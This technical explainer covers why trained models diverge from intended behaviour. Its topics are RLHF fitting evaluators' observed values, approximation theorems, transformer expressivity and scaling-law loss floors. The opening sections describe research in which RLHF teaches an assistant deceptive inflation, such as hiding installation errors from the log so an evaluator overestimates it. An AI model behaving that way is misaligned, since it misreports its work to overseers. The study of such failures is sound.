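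Let G be the true value of what the system did, and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. If each course of events always produces the same observations and evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. G_obs is therefore the training target, and a larger reward model only fits G_obs more closely.

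Lang and colleagues define the overestimate, E⁺, as G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimate, E⁻, is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. It follows that, in every case,

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF produces behavior that looks better than the best behavior but is worse. Its average G_obs is higher and its average G is lower, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its average E⁺ is higher, its average E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, because the system looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

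When an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log, RLHF can teach the wrong behaviour in two ways. In one example, the assistant can suppress error messages, and RLHF teaches it to do so if the evaluator doesn't sufficiently suspect that an empty log conceals a failure. In the other, a successful installation leaves the log empty unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the evaluator dislikes. If the evaluator is too sceptical of empty logs, RLHF teaches the assistant to produce the pages anyway. The right level of suspicion depends on facts that the evaluator can't see.

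Developers who knew what evaluators believe could correct for those beliefs by fitting the believed values to the comparisons. This may not recover the true values if different outcomes can produce the same observations. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log, and the evaluator considers them equally likely. Developers can then infer only the average of the two values from the comparisons, because adding 10 to one value and subtracting 10 from the other would not change any of the evaluator's choices.

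Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine G up to a constant exactly when no change of this kind is possible:

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here ker B is the set of changes to G that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes, and im Γ is the set of values that can arise by adding up rewards for individual states. Restricting to im Γ matters because a state has the same reward wherever it occurs, so a comparison in one situation can determine its reward in another. The condition holds in the detailed-logging example but fails in the error-message example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors.

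When the condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in G. The correction found the best behaviour in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. They knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly, which is the hardest part to reproduce with people.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, loosen that requirement. People don't hold beliefs about every detail of a system's environment, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about fewer features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute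 the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features, as long as their own list can represent everything the evaluator might value or believe. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that labellers' beliefs about a system's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs.

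### Telling the model about the evaluator, or informing the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) give the model a description of the evaluator with each training example. In deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope the model adjusts its answers to match. In the coin example, this would mean telling the model how reliable each labeller's signal was, then asking for the label that someone who saw the coin would give.

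One test used one-digit sums. The model had to judge whether a user's answer was correct, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied from 0.5 to 1.5, against 1 for correcting it. The average rate of false agreement was 21.6 per cent with accurate descriptions of the evaluator and 47.9 per cent without them. The 21.6 per cent average combines six training runs in which the model learned to use the description with three in which it did not. The test was also fairly easy, because the model had seen evaluators who rewarded the right behaviour. Whenever the reward for agreeing was below 1, correcting the user earned a higher reward.

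Another test trained a model on politically slanted articles with the slant described. When then asked for an unbiased article, the model produced an even-handed one 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent after ordinary training on the same articles. The rate was 82 per cent before any of this training. In both tests the researchers could describe how the feedback was wrong, whereas the labellers in the vault example don't know when the camera footage is misleading.

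The more direct remedy is to give the evaluators more information. *RLHS* (2025) attributes failures of RLHF to evaluators' uncertainty about the present or the future, and proposes showing people a simulation of an answer's consequences before collecting their feedback. This should help most when the consequences of a bad answer soon become visible, and less when the system has hidden them well. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap labels from ordinary evaluators with a few expensive ones from evaluators who see everything.

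Even a small set of expensive labels from informed evaluators can help with diagnosis. Developers can pick out the cases where informed and ordinary evaluators disagree, and check which group's labels the model's answers match. If they match the ordinary evaluators' labels, and larger models trained on the same labels match them more often, the model is learning those evaluators' mistakes. If the answers match neither group's labels and resemble an average, the model probably lacks an input.

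## Test whether the model class can represent the target

Even when the inputs determine the intended output, a model can fail because no function in its class comes close to the training target. The universal approximation theorems, a group of results from around 1990, concern only what neural networks can represent, although people often cite them as proof that a large enough network can learn anything. A team that suspects class misspecification therefore still has to test for it.

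### What the theorems guarantee

A network with one hidden layer computes a function of the form

G(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed activation function σ. The network's output G(x) is a weighted sum of the units' results. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) considered continuous activation functions that approach 0 as their input goes to −∞ and 1 as it goes to +∞. He proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.

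Others then widened the choice of activation function. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar result in 1989 for any function that rises from 0 to 1, even in jumps. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) requires only a continuous, bounded and non-constant function, and replaces the cube with any compact (closed and bounded) set. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) considers activation functions that are piecewise continuous and stay finite on bounded intervals. It proves that networks with such an activation function can approximate every continuous function on a compact set if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. This result covers the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which is common in modern networks but falls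 outside Hornik's 1991 theorem because it is unbounded.

Polynomial choices of σ fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree. If σ(t) = t², for example, every network computes a quadratic. The constants b also matter. Leshno and colleagues point out that units of the form sin(wx), with no constant, produce only functions with G(−x) = −G(x), so no number of them can approximate cos x on the interval from −1 to 1.

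### Why they hold

The proof by Leshno and colleagues is short when the activation function is smooth. Take a single input x and two units whose weights differ by a small amount h. Their difference, divided by h, is

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] ÷ h

As h shrinks, this approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is x·σ′(wx + b). Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ·σ⁽ᵏ⁾(wx + b), where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Setting w to zero leaves xᵏ times the constant σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b). Because σ is not a polynomial, this constant is non-zero for some b. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The proof extends to several inputs because sums of one-input functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function.

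For example, let σ be the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and take b = 1 and h = 0.1. Then

[σ(1 + 0.1x) − 2σ(1) + σ(1 − 0.1x)] ÷ (0.01 × σ″(1))

stays within about 0.0011 of x² everywhere from −1 to 1, using three hidden units. But the output weights are about −1,100, 2,200 and −1,100, and the expression in square brackets is never larger than about 0.0009. Common 16-bit arithmetic rounds values of σ in this range to the nearest 0.0005 or so, which would ruin the approximation. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and sets no limit on the weights.

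### What the guarantee leaves open

In the theorem, the network may depend on both the function and the tolerance. A network with a fixed number of units can represent only a limited class of functions, and some continuous functions lie far outside that class. The theorem also applies to every continuous function, so in the earlier example one network comes close to the intended function, x², and another comes close to the raters' average labels, x² + 0.5x.

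The curve x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows several of the gaps in the guarantee. Suppose we mark the points of the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and join them with ten straight lines. A network with ten ReLU units computes the result exactly:

G(x) = 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.2·max(0, x − 0.1) + … + 0.2·max(0, x − 0.9)

Between neighbouring points p and q, the line lies above the curve by (x − p)(q − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 0.05², or 0.0025. Doubling the number of pieces divides the maximum error by four.

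Outside the interval, the last line continues with a slope of (1 − 0.81) ÷ 0.1 = 1.9, so at x = 2 the network outputs 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 instead of 4. Adding units to make 100 pieces reduces the maximum error inside the interval to 0.000025, but only raises the output at x = 2 to 2.99. As the pieces shrink, the last one approaches the tangent to the curve at x = 1, so the output at x = 2 approaches 3, still 1 below the correct value.

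Many other networks fit the interval equally well. For example, we can add an eleventh unit, c·max(0, x − 1), which is zero from 0 to 1 for any value of c. At x = 2 it changes the output to 2.9 + c, which is 4 if c = 1.1 and 0 if c = −2.9. No amount of data from the interval can determine the right value of c. This is underspecification again, and it also matters when a trained agent meets situations absent from its training.

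The theorems don't provide a training method either. Cybenko assumes that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, which yields no weights. Leshno and colleagues' argument does yield weights, but finding them requires exact knowledge of the function. Gradient descent uses only a finite sample and may stop at different weights.

### How large the network must be

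Ten pieces were enough for one input, but dividing each of 20 inputs into ten pieces gives a grid of 10²⁰ cells. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) identified a large set of functions for which networks do much better. Each is a combination of waves in which high frequencies carry limited weight, measured by a number C. For any function in the set, some network with N hidden units has an average squared error of order C²/N, whatever the number of inputs. Barron compared this with methods that fix N functions in advance and adjust only how much of each to use. On the same set, the worst-case squared error of these methods shrinks no faster than 1/N^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, cutting the squared error to a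 tenth takes about ten times as many hidden units, or about 10¹⁰ times as many fixed functions. The network bound is less useful if C is enormous, which can happen when a function has many inputs.

A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw on the others, and then a small network processes each position separately. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a universal approximation theorem for this architecture. For any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors on a compact set, and any error tolerance, some transformer approximates the function within that tolerance. The tolerance applies to an average of the error,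 so the error at particular inputs can be larger. The width stays fixed, with two attention heads and four hidden units per layer, while the number of layers grows. The transformer also needs trainable position markers, because without them reordering the input would only reorder the output in the same way.

The construction amounts to a lookup table. The first layers round each input to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each position a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that "I" gets a different number in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The last layers convert each number to the desired output. The construction needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers, where d is now the length of each vector. For ten tokens of one number each and a spacing of 0.1, that is about 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues argue that no construction can do substantially better if all we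 know about the function is that it is continuous.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Yun and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs of a fixed length and allows the network to grow. A deployed language model has a fixed number of layers and must handle inputs of many lengths, which limits what it can represent much more tightly.

Computer scientists describe the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits. The circuit class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), collects the known results. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision proportional to log n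 can decide only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a fixed-depth circuit and stacks the circuits.

Transformers with constant precision are limited to AC⁰, the same class without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot decide whether most bits of an arbitrarily long string are 1, so these transformers can't either.

Working out the final order of five cups after many rearrangements is probably a task outside TC⁰. A person can do it with very little memory by updating the order after each move, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. A transformer that answers at once must combine all the moves in a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers widely conjecture that this problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out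 that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so many claims about what transformers cannot do depend on unproven assumptions.

Some limits have been proved without such an assumption. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) draws on the first such proof for multi-layer transformers that read text from left to right, as chatbots do. The limit depends on the product of the number of attention heads, the vector size and the precision. The paper also cites 2021 tests of Codex, an early code-writing model, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. A limit on depth could explain this pattern, but so could having seen few long chains in training.

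A model can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. In the cup game, it can write down the current order after every move. The next table gives the results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and Li and colleagues' result on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

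| Intermediate steps for an input of n tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None, or on the order of log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of n | Every regular language, but nothing that requires more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer program can decide |

Most of these results assume that precision grows with log n, and some use an idealised form of attention. The result for unlimited steps now also holds for softmax attention, which real models use.

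Intermediate steps therefore enlarge the model class without adding parameters. Looped transformers do something similar by running the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can carry out every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Adding layers can help too. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds a limit on one-layer transformers for depth-first search, where a program follows one path and backtracks when it gets stuck, and shows that two layers can overcome it. If a team only widens the layers for a long serial task, it may wrongly conclude that capacity doesn't matter, when the model needed more layers or intermediate steps.

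*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) stresses that a model cannot learn a solution it cannot represent, but a proof that a solution exists does not imply that the model can learn it through training.

### Can the model fit its training set?

The theorems seldom show whether a particular network is large enough, so developers rely on experiments. The easiest is to check whether the model can fit its training data. If it can't come close, it may be too small.

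A successful fit proves little, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the original labels. These are the results without regularization, the usual measures against overfitting.

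| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of noise. On ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on more than a million random labels without retuning.

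Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can match any labels on n examples with d inputs each. The construction resembles the ten straight lines. It projects the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point, then draws a piecewise-linear function through the labels. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 parameters are enough, which is less than a tenth of the number in the table's smallest network.

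The random labels contain no information about the images, so under log loss the training target gives every category a probability of 0.1 for every image. A model that doesn't use the image at all can represent this function. The trained networks instead assigned probabilities close to 1 to the labels they had memorised. They fitted the sample nearly perfectly but were far from the training target, even though their class contained it. In the earlier decomposition, class misspecification was zero and almost all of the error was finite-sample error.

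A good fit to the training set therefore shows that the class is rich enough to match those labels on those examples. It does not show that the model is close to the training target, and it cannot show that the target is the intended function, because the networks would have fitted careful, biased or random labels. It also doesn't indicate which network will do well on the true labels. All four fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy on the true labels ranged from about 50 to 86 per cent.

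*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images themselves. Training on random labels first can speed up or improve later training on new images, although it sometimes does harm because the later layers become too specialised. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a simple effective model class can't explain why large networks work, because networks with such a class would have failed to fit the random labels.

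A poor fit doesn't always mean that the model class can't represent the target. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet didn't converge on random labels when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The same architecture had fit 99.8 per cent of the random labels without the penalty, so the training procedure caused the failure, not the model class. Different labels for the same input also prevent a perfect fit, which is why a language model's training loss stays above zero on text with more than one plausible continuation.

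A useful check is to train on a few hundred examples with distinct inputs and no regularization. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a network needs only 3,672 parameters to fit 300 color images of 32×32 pixels. If a network with millions of parameters can't fit them, the cause is much more likely to be a bug or poor optimization than a lack of capacity.

### Does validation loss fall as the model grows?

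Another test trains models of several sizes on the same data and compares their loss on held-out validation examples. If the loss keeps falling as the models grow, the smaller ones probably lacked capacity, although larger models can also be easier to optimise, which would produce the same pattern. If the loss levels off, the class may now contain the training target, or there may be too little data for larger models to do better.

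Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) gives a way to see this. For a network with N hidden units and d inputs, trained on m examples, the squared error is at most of the order of

C²/N + (N·d·log m)/m

where C is the same measure of high frequencies as before. The first term is class misspecification and the second is finite-sample error. To see how they trade off, set C to 1, use ten inputs and ignore the unknown constants.

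| Hidden units | Class misspecification | Total with 10,000 examples | Total with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.053 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.393 | 0.031 |

With 10,000 examples, the best network size is about ten units, but class misspecification still accounts for about half the error at that size, and larger networks are clearly better with a million examples. A developer who tested only with 10,000 examples might wrongly conclude that capacity is no longer a problem. These figures come from upper bounds, and the validation loss of a large modern network often levels off where the bound would rise, but a plateau caused by scarce data can lead to the same mistake.

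To check whether data is the limit, developers can repeat the comparison with different amounts of it. If halving the data noticeably raises the loss at the plateau, data was a limit. If training loss keeps falling as models grow while validation loss stays flat, the larger models are fitting chance patterns in the training data. If both stay flat, the cause may be missing inputs, noisy labels or an optimizer that works poorly at the larger size. Settings such as the learning rate often need retuning as a model grows, and a team that keeps the small model's settings may mistake poor optimization for the limit of the model class. With enough runs, developers can fit a scaling law to the results.

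### Can a larger class fit a known target?

The most controlled test uses an artificial task with a known answer. Developers choose a function that resembles the real one in some important way and generate as many correctly labeled examples as they like. In a serial task such as the cup game, they can compute the correct final order for any sequence of moves. The lowest achievable error is zero because the inputs fully determine the labels, and training on fresh examples at every step keeps finite-sample error small. Any large error that remains on new examples from the same range must therefore come from the model class or from optimization.

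Developers can often separate these two causes by setting the weights by hand. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, they could load the ten-unit network above. If its maximum error is 0.0025 and a trained network of the same size does much worse, the class was adequate and training failed to find the solution. When nobody can write down a solution, developers can train from several starting points and with different optimizers, which is a weaker check. A single success proves that the class is adequate, but repeated failure doesn't prove otherwise.

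This test can mislead if the examples cover too narrow a range. A transformer without intermediate steps might learn to track ten moves of the cups but fail at a hundred, just as the ten-piece network was accurate up to 1 and wrong at 2. It helps to test the model on longer sequences than it saw in training, and then to train it on longer ones too. If the model needs more layers to learn each new length, but learns every length at its original depth when it can write out the intermediate orders, then depth was the limit. A model that passes may still fail on the real task if the real function is harder than the artificial one, or if there is too little real data to identify the real function.

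## Interpret the irreducible loss in a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Developers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to plan a large run. The formula levels off at a constant, the irreducible loss, which people often describe as the best any model could do. For a language model, "best" means predicting the training text as well as possible, and a model that did so could still give false answers.

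The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. The term A/N^a shrinks as the model grows. With unlimited data, the loss would exceed E by only this term, so it roughly measures class misspecification. The term B/D^b shrinks as the data grow and roughly measures finite-sample error. Either term may also include some optimization error. With an exponent of 0.35, close to later estimates of both a and b, halving a term takes about seven times as many parameters or tokens.

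### Why E estimates the entropy of the data

Let p be the true distribution of the next token after some text, and q the model's prediction. The average log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows p exactly. The second is the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over all texts gives the same identity for the whole corpus. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove an upper bound on the second part. Their bound, like Barron's, has one term for limited data and another for limited model size.

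*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) proposes interpreting E as an estimate of the entropy and the shrinking terms as an estimate of the KL divergence. The paper states the assumption behind this interpretation, which is that a transformer could match the data distribution exactly given unlimited data and then unlimited size and computation. If transformers of every size missed some part of the distribution, the resulting extra loss would never shrink, and E would overstate the entropy.

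Their results for images support the interpretation. They fitted E once to loss against model size and again to loss against training computation. The two estimates were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for images of 8×8 pixels, and 2.20 and 2.21 for 32×32 pixels. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The estimates for computer-generated mathematics problems agreed much less closely, at 0.28 and 0.14. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate, and their fitted curve has no constant and falls towards zero.

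Language may not have a single entropy. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) observes that there is no true generative model of language from which to define one. The value also depends on how much earlier text the model can read, because missing inputs add to the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), estimates of the entropy of text converge extremely slowly. It is safest to treat E as a property of a particular corpus, tokenizer and context length.

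*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a model's probabilities approximate the true distribution of language, on the grounds that different models give different probabilities. But models with different KL divergences from the same target must differ from one another, so this variation shows only that they have not reached the target. Another result in the paper is a bigger problem for estimating E. The paper splits the loss into three parts and tests 32 models. Only one part, which depends on how highly a model ranks the correct token, followed a power law. Its share of the loss shrinks in larger models, so a curve fitted to small models may extrapolate badly.

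### When the corpus is wrong 30 per cent of the time

A model whose loss equals the entropy has a KL divergence of zero, so it reproduces the data distribution, including its errors. The gap between a model's loss and the true entropy therefore measures how far the model is from the training target, but not how far that target is from the intended function.

Suppose a question appears many times in the corpus, followed by the right answer in 70 per cent of cases and by the same wrong answer in the rest. If a model gives the right answer with probability q, its expected loss on the answer is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

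| Probability of the right answer | Loss in nats | Distance above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.950 | 0.339 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The perfect imitator gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and has the lowest possible loss, 0.611. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time serves the developers' purpose much better, but its loss is 1.389, which is 0.778 higher. That is also a higher loss than a coin toss would have, or a model that gives the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. This happens because log loss severely penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything that occurs often, and the wrong answer occurs often in this data.

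Pretrained language models seem to match the frequencies in text quite closely. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether 45 public models were calibrated, meaning that tokens to which a model gives a probability of 70 per cent come next about 70 per cent of the time. They fitted a simple correction to each model's confidence in its top choice, and it never improved the loss on new text by more than 0.05 per cent. More flexible corrections improved it by less than 0.34 per cent. But good calibration does not mean that a model has reached the training target, because a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is also calibrated.

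Developers can get better answers from the imitator without retraining it. If they always take its most probable answer instead of sampling, it answers this question correctly every time, but it also answers incorrectly every time when the most common answer in the corpus is wrong. They can also change the text before the question. If medical textbooks answer the question correctly 95 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator does the same when the preceding text reads like a medical textbook.

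The total loss is too coarse to reveal such errors. If questions like this one account for one token in 100,000, answering them correctly 99 per cent of the time adds about 0.000008 nats to the average loss per token. No published estimate of E is nearly that precise.

### How uncertain E is

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues. They recovered the data for 240 of the runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the same formula. The last two rows of the next table apply each fit to a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same as Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law.

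| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 406.4/N^0.339 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.285 | 2,085.4/D^0.366 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Distance above E | 0.227 | 0.157 |

The two fits predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 3 per cent, but under the first fit the model is about 45 per cent further from its training target than under the second. The difference between the two values of E equals the average loss a model would add if, at about one token in six, it assigned probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent to two continuations whose true probabilities were 70 and 30 per cent.

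Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a fault in the original fitting procedure, which the original team confirmed. The procedure averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the value being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped early. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. The new estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, assuming the formula is right.

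For code, the estimate of irreducible loss depends more on the choice of formula than on the fitting. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on program code and fitted two laws to the results. Hoffmann's form gave an irreducible loss of E = 0.219. A more flexible form called Farseer gave zero. Farseer fitted slightly better (an average error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03 per cent) and predicted three larger runs more accurately. Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no ceiling on the benefits of scale. But if the entropy of code were zero, a good enough model could predict every comment and variable name with certainty, which is hard to believe. With unlimited data, the fitted Farseer formula gives a loss of about 0.23 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.014 for one with a trillion. The trillion-parameter figure is a large extrapolation,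 because the largest of the 117 models had only 3.8 billion parameters.

Even with the formula fixed, the runs may not determine a single answer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs using the usual procedure, then looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well but gave the most extreme predictions at 300 times the largest training computation. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimization caused part of the spread, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits, which is more informative than a single value.

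The choice of runs also matters. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's form with one in which the effects of size and data interact. The two had similar errors at the furthest scale tested when fitted to a full grid of runs, but Hoffmann's form had about six times the error of the other when both were fitted to an L-shaped part of the grid.

Developers can still use scaling laws to plan how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. E is a constant, so it doesn't affect which division gives the lowest predicted loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice on this division is robust.

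Good models also provide a check on E, because the true entropy cannot exceed a loss that some model has already achieved on the same text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this check on web pages collected in August 2026. Their best estimate of the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.352. They lowered the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. On these figures, the model could be almost at its training target, or up to 22 per cent of its loss could still be reducible. (Estimates per byte and per token are not directly comparable, since a token usually covers several bytes.)

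### Whether the floor limits reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, interprets the irreducible loss as a limit on how reliable a model can be. The paper derives a law of the form

L(N, D) = max(parameter term, data term) + H(Y | X)

plus smaller terms, where X is the prompt, Y the target output and H(Y | X) the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It then defines a reliability ceiling, R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves. The gap between R* and 1 has two parts. Further information, such as a retrieved document, could close the resolvable part. The subjective part remains because some tasks, such as creative writing, have no single correct output. The ceiling follows from the data processing inequality, so no increase in size or data can raise it.

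The mathematics is sound, but the interpretation uses Y in two ways. Y must be the text in the corpus for H(Y | X) to be the floor of the training loss, but it must be the correct output for R* to describe reliability. These are the same only if the corpus contains no errors. Suppose the correct answer is yes for half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the recorded answer to each question in the corpus is correct 70 per cent of the time, with errors at random. The uncertainty about the recorded answer is 1 bit without the question and 0.881 bits with it, so R* is only 0.119, even though a model could still give the correct answer every time.

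A model that always gives the true answer and one that always gives the false answer both reach this ceiling exactly, because mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about another, whether or not they agree. Extra context can make the problem worse, as the labeller's signal did in the coin example. For example, if each prompt named an author who was consistently right or wrong on each question, the ceiling would rise to 1, and a model could reach it by repeating each author's mistakes.

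The law's max form is doubtful too. If only the larger term counted, adding parameters would barely help when data were the bottleneck. Luo and colleagues found that loss fell as models grew at every amount of data they tested, although Majumdar's smaller terms might account for some of this. As evidence of ceilings, Majumdar cites benchmarks on which the leading models score similarly. Their scores are nearly perfect on mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tasks. That fits the theory, but wrong answer keys or inconsistent graders would also hold scores down.

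### What happened to truthfulness as models grew

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and people were truthful on 94 per cent. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the model with 6 billion parameters scored about 17 points lower than the one with 125 million. On ordinary trivia questions of similar form, larger models did better.

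This pattern, called inverse scaling, arose partly because small models often gave vague or irrelevant answers, which counted as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also used GPT-3 to select many of the questions, discarding most of those it answered correctly. So the pattern does not prove that bigger imitators become less truthful, although many people took it as proof.

The trend did not last. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla answered 43.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without examples, against 29.5 per cent for Gopher, an earlier model that had used about the same amount of computation. They concluded that better modelling of the training text could alone improve truthfulness. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), the pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but it improved greatly after training on human feedback. Multiple-choice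 scores should be read with some caution, because Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple rules could pick about 80 per cent of the correct options without seeing the questions.

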